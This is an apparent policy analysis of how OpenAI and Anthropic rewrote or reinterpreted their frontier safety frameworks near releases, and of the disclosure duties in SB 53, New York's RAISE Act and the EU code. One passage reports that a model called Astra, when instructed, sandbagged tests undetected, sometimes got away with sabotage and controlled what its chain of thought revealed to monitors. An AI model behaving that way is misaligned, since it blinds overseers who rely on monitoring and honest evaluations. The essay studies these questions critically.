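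OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the framework ties the halt to reaching the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet found that Astra had reached it, only that it could not rule this out. For a model forecast to reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI did impose. The second is that OpenAI had specified the controls on August 7, so the halt ended almost as soon as it began.

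The first defence is better, although it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in May that, out of caution, it had treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. The second is weak. The August 7 list includes kinds of control, such as restricted network access and encryption of the weights, but does not specify how strong each must be. On August 18 OpenAI said it had spent the weeks since the breach defining its requirements and had only started to implement them.

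On a narrow reading, OpenAI probably did not break the framework, but it did less than most people who read the framework in 2025 would have expected. It is also hard to say when the halt should have ended, because OpenAI never announced a date on which the Critical standard was complete.

### A standard that nobody could fail

Blank standards raise the suspicion that a developer will fill them with whatever it has already built. The Astra case gives this some support, but OpenAI also made sacrifices that a company would not have made if it only wanted to rename its existing practice. It lost two weeks of some of its most important training and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

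OpenAI also could have used outside test results to argue that Astra was below the Critical threshold, but it did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Irregular, a security company, which saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven challenges in the hardest group. OpenAI gave more weight to its own trials. In one, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. In another, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Rating Astra Critical was reasonable given this evidence.

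The safeguards are harder to judge. OpenAI published no pass marks for them before the results, so nobody outside the company can say whether Astra's score was high enough. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI has further filters behind them.

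Monitoring is a more serious example, since OpenAI relies on it to catch a model that acts against instructions. Part of the monitoring involves reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI says in the system card that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stresses that the model was instructed to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, if OpenAI had written in 2025 that a Critical model must be at least as easy to monitor as the last one, Astra would have failed, and OpenAI would have had to delay the release or amend the rule in public.

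OpenAI wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public received a summary on release day. On September 1, OpenAI had declined to give a date for the broad release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers. Outside experts had almost no time to examine the standard before it applied to a model on sale. Six days after the release, OpenAI added caveats to the system card's section on alignment, including one that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

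### Could OpenAI or Anthropic have written the standard earlier?

Both companies have a respectable defence for leaving standards unwritten. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic says it cannot anticipate which measures will suit models "far beyond the current frontier". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry association the Frontier Model Forum, similarly calls it challenging to set thresholds and develop safeguards for advanced cyber risks. If a company writes a detailed standard too early, the standard will contain mistakes that the company will have to correct late, probably while a model is waiting for release. Anthropic's insider footnote may have been such a mistake.

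The Astra case supports this defence in one respect. OpenAI learned of unaddressed weaknesses in its research systems from the Hugging Face breach, and it based its monitoring of Astra's customers on lessons from its internal use of the model. A detailed Critical standard written in April 2025 would probably have left some of this out.

But the defence works much better for detailed methods than for aims. The first part of the standard in *Path to Astra* nearly restates the Critical threshold as a prohibition. The threshold describes certain attacks, and the safeguards must prevent people from using Astra to carry them out. Anyone who had the threshold could have written that part in April 2025. Anthropic did something similar for AI R&D-5 when it said that ASL-4 security would protect against state-level thieves but didn't say how.

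OpenAI had also foreseen the second part. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI warned that a model that can get around sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track every other risk. It also listed limits on a model's access to the outside world, and oversight that detects and prevents harm, as examples of safeguards against a misaligned model. Isolation, restricted networks and encryption were ordinary security measures long before Astra. OpenAI could have required all three for Critical models in 2025 and left only their exact strength for later.

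"Far beyond the current frontier" is also a poor description of the next level up. In 2023, Anthropic promised to look only one level ahead, and OpenAI had published its Critical threshold 16 months before it needed the safeguards. Leaving those safeguards unwritten may have been reasonable for most of that time. It became harder to defend in February 2026, when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, because Critical was then the next level.

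OpenAI is now in the same position with biology. It already applies its High safeguards there, and it says in the Astra system card that it is beginning to prepare for the Critical threshold. It is developing four scenarios of how an expert might misuse a model, has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, and is considering a list of safeguards. Astra scored below the provisional marks on all four current tests for Critical biology. It came closest on predicting which variants of a virus's protein shell would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored almost the same on that test.

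OpenAI expects to change these marks as it learns more. It has just retired two older tests, one of them partly because the name of a setting revealed part of the answer. So neither the tests for this threshold nor the safeguards are settled. But no model appears to have crossed the threshold yet, and OpenAI could publish the aims of its Critical biology safeguards now, before it knows which model they will delay.

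## Replacing the whole framework next to a release

OpenAI replaced its entire 2023 Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, one day before it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In the replacement, version 2, OpenAI left its Critical safeguards blank. Anthropic replaced its entire policy in February 2026, between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

A rewrite is harder to judge than a single edit because the developer has changed the categories, leaving many old sentences with no counterpart in the new text. One framework is stricter than another across the board only if it requires at least as much of every possible model, and after a rewrite, usually neither the old framework nor the new one does. For example, OpenAI's old text restricted a model that could sway a whole country but was otherwise harmless, and the new text does not. But the new text requires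 safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, which the old text barely covered. It therefore makes more sense to compare what each text required of a particular model.

### What OpenAI changed the day before o3

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk categories and four levels, from Low to Critical. OpenAI promised to rate each model twice, with and without its safeguards, and to release it only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower. Version 2 has three categories and keeps only the High and Critical levels.

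| Subject | 2023 text | Version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | High if the model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Not covered | Looser |
| Weapons, High level | A novice can make a known threat, or an expert a new one | A novice can make a known biological or chemical threat | Mostly looser |
| Cyberattacks, High level | Finds valuable flaws in hardened targets alone, or carries out a detailed plan alone | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Similar, perhaps tighter |
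| AI research, High level | Does open-ended research tasks on production code that bring self-improvement closer | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Unclear |
| Versions tested | Includes versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Versions that rarely refuse, with fine-tuning depending on users' access | Looser |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the tests | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Looser |

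OpenAI says persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now relies on usage rules and on investigating misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought downgrading persuasion was a mistake, and an unnamed safety researcher who found it reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Mowshowitz makes a more specific objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). The framework covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, but a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of remedying the harm it causes. o3 is probably not that persuasive, but a preparedness framework is meant for future models that could be.

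The change to fine-tuning got less attention. Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrow task, which a malicious user could use to bring out a dangerous skill. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning in its new testing rules only as an example of what to do if it plans to release the weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". "Quietly" is fair, because OpenAI describes the new testing rules in the change log as "more detail".

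Mowshowitz rightly warns readers not to rely on that change log. It lists twelve changes but omits that OpenAI ended mandatory audits and the duty to retest whenever effective compute more than doubled, and removed the category for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI writes in the log that it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work, but Medium had been the highest level at which it could release a model.

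Losing that ceiling matters less than it seems. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. But the old ceiling applied to a model's rating with safeguards in place, so OpenAI could always have released a dangerous model if its safeguards lowered the rating enough. Mowshowitz calls the new rule a large retreat, then says a few lines later that it is not a functional change.

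OpenAI's old plan for checking safeguards was also poor. It planned to repeat its dangerous-capability tests on the safeguarded model. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, explains in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that such a model usually refuses a plain request and so gets a low score, even though a determined user can still jailbreak it. Under version 2, OpenAI assesses how well each safeguard works. He thinks this is much clearer. He also welcomes the new attention to misaligned models inside the company and does not object to dropping persuasion. But version 2 replaces the old framework's definite ceiling with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and he objects that this leaves open how sure the company must be.

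The clause on rivals drew the angriest reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed. Goldman and Kahn quoted a one-sentence version of the clause. The full text requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and to judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Goldman and Kahn also write that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had released a similar one. This overstates the clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards but not abandon them. Stein-Perlman liked the clause, partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. The clause did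 not affect o3, which OpenAI did not rate High in any category.

### How the old framework would have rated o3

In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three remaining categories. The card gives no ratings under the 2023 framework, but it contains enough results to guess what they would have been.

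| Category in the 2023 text | Evidence in the system card | Probable old rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | The models help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat; no nuclear or radiological tests reported | Medium, close to High |
| Cyberattacks | o3 solved 59 percent of professional-level hacking puzzles, but neither model completed a simulated network attack without partial solution code | Below High |
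| Autonomy | o3 reproduced 44 percent of a set of code changes by OpenAI staff, but scored 18 percent at replicating research papers | Below High |
| Persuasion | No test reported | Unknown |

OpenAI's summary of the biology results almost repeats its old definition of Medium. But the company also says several tests indicate that its models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, a capability that would have made them High under either text. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, both models beat 63 percent, the 80th percentile score among PhD experts, but not the experts' consensus score of 80 percent. The tests did not separately measure whether an expert could use the models to design a new threat, which counted as High under the old text.

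o3 was so close to the threshold that the change to fine-tuning could have affected its rating. OpenAI tested "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer even unsafe requests. The card describes no version trained specifically for weapons work, and OpenAI concedes that more fine-tuning could bring out abilities it had not observed. If OpenAI had followed the 2023 text exactly, it might have rated o3 High before safeguards.

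OpenAI could probably have released the model even with a High rating. The release versions refused every operational planning step in the long-form biology test, so they would have scored lower when OpenAI repeated the test with safeguards on. A High rating would mainly have required OpenAI to protect the model better against theft. OpenAI also voluntarily built a monitor for dangerous biology conversations. In a simulation, the monitor missed 4 of the 309 conversations that human testers had flagged, though the simulation did not include attackers who adapt after being blocked.

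Stein-Perlman says OpenAI had already been ignoring its promises on fine-tuned testing and independent audits. If he is right, the rewrite made the framework match what the company was already doing, and without it OpenAI would have broken those promises again with o3. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the timing, but it also means the rewrite probably changed little about how OpenAI tested o3.

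Persuasion is the exception, because nobody outside the company can work out how o3 would have been rated under the old framework. The old High level was demanding and o3 was probably below it, but OpenAI had promised in 2023 to measure persuasion risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems approached them. Without a published score for o3, her worry can't be confirmed or ruled out.

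OpenAI ran its tests throughout training, so most of them took place while the 2023 text was in force. METR's outside tests of the models' autonomy alone took 15 days. Yet the Safety Advisory Group used the categories of version 2 for its verdict, and that version was one day old when the models were released. The group either applied the new categories within a day or, more likely, worked from a draft. The public had at most a day to read the new rules before OpenAI released the models under them.

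OpenAI was also under pressure over how quickly it tested its models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Financial Times report from the week before that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to the updated framework and said OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous". Version 2 of the framework makes automated tests the standard and slower studies with human experts optional, because OpenAI now releases models more often. That is a sensible response, but it also made short testing periods easier to defend.

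OpenAI may have a record of when staff proposed each change. The 2023 procedure required any team that wanted to change the framework to submit the new wording along with the evidence for and against it, a requirement that version 2 drops. If OpenAI followed that procedure when it wrote version 2, its files should show whether staff proposed the narrower testing before or after they saw o3's results.

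### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Anthropic left more time before its next major model. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and the company assessed Mythos Preview in April, under the lightly revised version 3.1. But a model in use by April was almost certainly in training by late February, so Anthropic's leaders could probably guess roughly what it would be able to do.

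Anthropic's change log is even less helpful than OpenAI's. Its entry for version 3.0 describes the update only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post, whereas Anthropic wrote a full paragraph about the change to a single footnote in version 2.2.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Before releasing a notably more capable model, Anthropic decides whether it is safely below each threshold | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a discussion of any significantly more capable model when it releases one |
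| A model above a threshold must have the required safeguards before release or storage | Anthropic keeps ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks, and recommends stronger safeguards to the whole industry |
| At AI R&D-4, Anthropic must make a written case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptably low | The threshold is gone, and Risk Reports cover the danger of sabotage by AI systems |
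| If Anthropic cannot secure a model, it deletes the weights and pauses comparable models in training | Anthropic delays highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors contain the risk better |

Most of these were conditions that Anthropic had to meet before a release. Anthropic now mainly promises to explain its decisions instead, at the time or afterwards. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves releases based on the company's risk assessments, but no binding standard sets the safeguards a model must have at the higher thresholds.

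The same is true of models that only Anthropic's staff use. The company now has 30 days to publish a discussion of such a model after deciding that it poses significant extra risk. GovAI welcomes the coverage of internal models, which gives outsiders information they lacked. But the old policy required safeguards to be in place before staff used the model, and a report a month later cannot replace those safeguards.

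Version 3.0 also tightened some duties. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to try significantly to match any competitor's safeguard that clearly works better than its own and would cost it no more, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

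The timing looks worst for the removal of AI R&D-4, because Anthropic had conceded earlier the same month that this threshold was getting hard to rule out for Opus 4.6. But crossing it would have required little more than writing the case about misaligned models, since ASL-3 security was already in place. GovAI notes that Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

Anthropic gained much more from the rewrite at the higher thresholds. Mythos 5 came close to the threshold for novel weapons, and without the rewrite Anthropic might have had to choose in June between a pause and a last-minute amendment.

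### The case for the exchange

In its announcement, Anthropic argues that the old policy relied on clearer evidence than anyone could produce. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which left the level of risk unclear, and laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels alone.

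Anthropic's example of an impossible safeguard doesn't justify dropping a commitment to SL4 security. The example is RAND's finding that SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible". But GovAI equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, one level lower, and Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 to the industry at the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. To justify dropping SL4, Anthropic needs its other argument, that a company which slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones.

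The company also says it could have made the unwritten ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for choosing the more visible course of dropping the promise to pause, which Karnofsky openly called the biggest change in version 3.0.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the clause about competitors to escape it, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option. They had never thought a pause likely, and they stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They also expect the Risk Reports and the list of safety goals to make the company more open about its reasoning.

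Yet they concede that the old promise was useful even if Anthropic never paused, because it would have made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more embarrassing. An actual pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release would get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

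The argument about competitors justifies dropping a promise to pause unilaterally, but it does not explain why Anthropic replaced so few of the old conditions with others it could meet. Williams and Freund suggest committing to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and requiring board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have required Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued, and board approval would have restored a fixed check before release.

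## What the law requires when a policy changes near a release

Until the end of 2025, a developer that broke its own safety framework could face criticism, but no law specifically penalized it for doing so. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers may still change those frameworks at any time and explain the change afterwards. New York has adopted almost the same rule, and the European Union also asks for notice only after a developer has decided on a change.

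### California's 30 days

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the entry for the law in AGORA's database of AI laws, says such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification "within 30 days".

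The law does not specify when the 30 days begin, but the obvious starting point is the day the company changes its framework. On that reading, a company could change its framework, release a model under the new text and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. This lenient reading is probably right, though no court appears to have ruled on it. A critic could argue that the old text binds the company until it publishes the new one, because the law requires a company to comply with the same framework it publishes. But a change would then have no effect before publication, and the 30-day deadline would have little purpose.

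OpenAI rewrote its safety framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3, and published the new text at once. SB 53 did not exist yet. If it had been in force, OpenAI could have waited until May 15 to publish the new framework. People would then have used o3 for 29 days while the public could read only the 2023 framework, in which OpenAI had promised to measure persuasion risk.

OpenAI would have had to word its release documents carefully during that month. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report by the day of a release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Someone who compared such a report on o3 with the framework on the website would have noticed that persuasion was missing from the report. If OpenAI had written only that it had met its framework, most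 people would have assumed it meant the published one. The law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance, and this might well have been one. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but a company that had replaced its framework the day before would struggle to use that defence.

A developer's own promises can be stricter than the law. Anthropic has committed to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect. If that policy is Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company would break the law by using the 30 days that SB 53 otherwise allows, unless it first changed the promise.

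It is not always obvious which document the law applies to. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which need not be the developer's best-known safety policy. OpenAI now has both its Preparedness Framework and a separate document on how it meets its legal obligations. A developer could put modest promises in the document it treats as legally binding and ambitious ones in another, then argue that only the first is enforceable. A court might not accept this, since both documents could fit the definition.

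The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 also leaves "material modification" undefined. This gives developers a reason to describe a change as minor, since they may not have to justify one that is only a clarification. Anthropic called its May 2026 revision of CB-2 a clarification, although the new wording made the threshold harder to meet in most respects. Anthropic published both wordings anyway, but another company could use the same label as a reason to say nothing about a change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers.

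SB 53 requires little disclosure even from a developer that admits to a material change. The developer must publish the change but does not have to send it to any state agency. It also does not have to say when its staff proposed the change, what they knew about the next model, or whether that model would have passed under the old text. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. SB 53 also has no rule on which version of the policy applies to a model already in development.

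### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. It closely follows the California law in many respects (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

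The amended Act sets the same 30-day deadline for developers to publish material modifications and their justification, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

Lawmakers also dropped a requirement that would have helped outsiders judge late amendments. Under the original Act, a developer had to adopt its safety protocol before releasing a model and provide it to the authorities. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, developers must still publish safety plans, but no longer before a release. The original rule would have given the authorities a copy of what the developer promised before the release to compare with any later version, although the developer could still have changed its protocol the night before a launch.

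New York may be able to fix some of these gaps without a new law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office could plausibly define a material modification or specify what a justification must contain. It would have a weaker legal basis for requiring notice before a change, because lawmakers set the deadline after the change.

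Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the safety chapter published in July 2025, a signatory must give each update of its safety framework a date, a version number and a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. It must give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, access to the update within five business days of confirming it. A developer that changed its framework the day before a release could therefore wait until several days after the release to share the update. Signatories need to publicly release only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

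### Why a legal duty makes amending more attractive

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

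The law penalizes a developer for breaking its framework but not for changing it, so it increases the expected loss from a breach and leaves the loss from an amendment almost the same. Suppose, in invented units, that a developer would lose 5 by delaying a model until it met a rule, and 2 in bad publicity by amending the rule. If it broke the rule secretly, it would have a 20 percent chance of being caught and losing 5 in reputation, an expected loss of 1. Without a law, the secret breach has the smallest expected loss. If the law adds 10 to the loss from being caught, mostly through a lawsuit and its consequences, the expected loss from a breach rises to 3 (20 percent of 15), and amending the rule, at 2, becomes the option with the smallest expected loss.

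The public benefits somewhat, because it can see an amendment but not a secret breach. But the model goes on sale with the same safeguards either way. A higher penalty would not change the outcome in this example, because the developer is no longer considering a breach. The developer would comply only if amending cost more than 5, for instance because a compulsory notice period delayed the launch anyway.

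SB 53 also makes a breach harder to hide. If employees who handle a developer's most serious safety risks have reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections give a developer another reason to amend a rule before breaking it. After the amendment, an employee who objects to the lower safeguard has no breach of the rule to report, and to be protected would instead need reason to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public.

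An amendment does not undo an earlier breach. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic's change to the insider footnote would have met the publication rule a month before the deadline. But the Attorney General could still have investigated whether Anthropic had complied in the days before May 14, and perhaps obtained the date of the capability decision, which outsiders don't have.

A regular audit might have found such dates without an investigation. According to California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers, starting in 2030, to have an outside auditor check each year whether they complied with their own protocols. The auditor would have had to decide which version of the protocols applied to each model. The final law requires developers only to describe their approach to using third parties.

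A developer can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic turned many of its commitments into recommendations for the industry in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. The law probably wasn't the original cause, since Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, seven months before California enacted SB 53. But the law gives any developer now writing a framework a reason to prefer vague promises, because they are harder to break.

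### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not rule out High capability because the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. On some of the tests it scored only slightly higher than its predecessor, such as 90 percent against 87 percent on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications.

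Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when a model has High cybersecurity capability. These safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

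OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. It said the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the system card to clarify the framework's intent. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had agreed. The company was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

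A model that can hack but needs constant direction has fewer chances to sabotage its developer than one that works alone for days. That is a reason to add OpenAI's condition to the framework, but it does not show that the condition was already there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that after reading the documents he did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was blaming the wording because it did not want to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

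Even under OpenAI's reading, the model would not be cleared if it had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that it lacked this ability, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It treated the two conditions differently, assuming High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but accepting the lack of a demonstration as enough to conclude that the model was not autonomous.

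The system card also gives the critics some support. In it, OpenAI writes that the model can take on long-running tasks and that its method of condensing earlier work allows "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". This is not conclusive, because a model might work steadily on a coding task for hours and still fail when it has to decide for itself what to do. But a company that cannot measure an ability well has little basis for making a safeguard depend on it.

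No finding for or against OpenAI appears to be public. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that in July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, some experts again doubted that the company had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

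On November 16, California sued OpenAI over that attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The claims on its first page are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for a breach of SB 53. A judge could decide both claims without saying what the Preparedness Framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General.

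The lawsuit also suggests that even an official with legal powers may find it hard to establish when a developer made a decision. The Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has shared information constructively.

### Reinterpreting a rule instead of amending it

OpenAI could have avoided most of the legal argument by adding the autonomy condition to its framework on February 4, releasing GPT-5.3-Codex the next day, and publishing the new text and the reasons for the change by March 6. The Midas Project could still have criticised the change, but its case that OpenAI had broken the law would have been much weaker. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The law lets a company choose its own plan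 and change it as needed, so long as the company follows the plan and is honest about it.

| What the developer does before a release | What SB 53 requires it to publish about the change | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | Nothing specific, but its release report must not mislead | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Amends the rule | The new text and a justification within 30 days | Small, if it publishes on time |
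| Reinterprets the rule | Nothing specific, but its release report must not mislead | The same as for a breach, if a court rejects the reading |

Reinterpreting a policy can still appeal to a developer. The developer does not have to admit that the old text required more, and it can find the ambiguity after the release, when an amendment would come too late. Its staff may also sincerely believe that the text always meant what they now take it to mean. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists GPT-5.3-Codex under "Evading the rules", but the public evidence does not show whether OpenAI settled on its reading before or after it saw the model's results.

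OpenAI promptly disclosed in the system card that it reads the framework as having an autonomy condition, whereas SB 53 would have allowed the company to keep an amendment private for a month. But someone who consults only the framework could easily miss a clarification in one model's system card. And if the framework requires misalignment safeguards only for autonomous models, every later model that is High in cybersecurity but not autonomous is exempt too.

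Anthropic's clause on unintended ambiguities lets the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decide what they mean. This is more orderly than finding an ambiguity during a public dispute, because everyone knows in advance who will decide. But it also lets that person choose what a rule means while deciding whether to approve a model.

Anthropic could argue in court that it complied with its framework by following the officer's reading, because the clause lets the officer interpret it. The best counterargument is that this power covers only unintentional ambiguity, so the officer cannot use it to override a clear sentence. A judge would also have to consider who should bear the consequences of unclear drafting. In contract law, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, because that party could have made it clear. A safety framework is not a contract,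 but the same reasoning applies to a company that writes its own rules.

SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. If a judge decided that OpenAI's framework had required the safeguards, the company's sincere belief in another reading might excuse what it told the public about GPT-5.3-Codex but not its failure to apply them, though the judge might set a lower penalty because of that belief.

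## Which version should govern a model already in training or evaluation

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But if a developer changes its framework every few weeks, a model in training could be subject to any of several versions. Neither the law nor Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has a rule for which version applies, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not appear to have one either.

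If the missing rule on which version governs a model counts as an unintended ambiguity, the two officers who propose Anthropic's amendments could also decide, model by model, whether an amendment applies. Anthropic said in version 2.2 that it would aim to clarify any such ambiguity in the next update, but it has updated the policy five times since without clarifying this one.

The same gap would affect the yearly outside review that Anthropic has promised. Six versions were in force at some point in the twelve months to August 2026, so a reviewer covering that period would have to choose among them before checking anything.

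### Four answers

| Answer | What the model must meet | Dates an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training-start version | The text in force on the day its pretraining began | Start of pretraining, usually secret |
| Decision version | The text in force on the day of the capability decision | Date of the decision, usually secret |
| Release version | The text in force on the day customers first get the model | Release date, public |
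| Stricter-of-two test | Every requirement that either the training-start version or the release version places on it | Start of pretraining and release date |

Under the stricter-of-two test, a model crosses a threshold if it does so under either version's wording. If either the training-start version or the release version requires monitoring that catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts and the other requires 80 percent, the model's monitoring must catch 95 percent.

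The decision version has some appeal as a compromise because the safeguards become compulsory at the capability decision, but the developer could delay that decision until an amendment has taken effect. Some decisions also concern no particular model. For example, the finding on the AI research threshold that Zinner spotted in Anthropic's November 2026 prospectus gives no decision date for any existing model.

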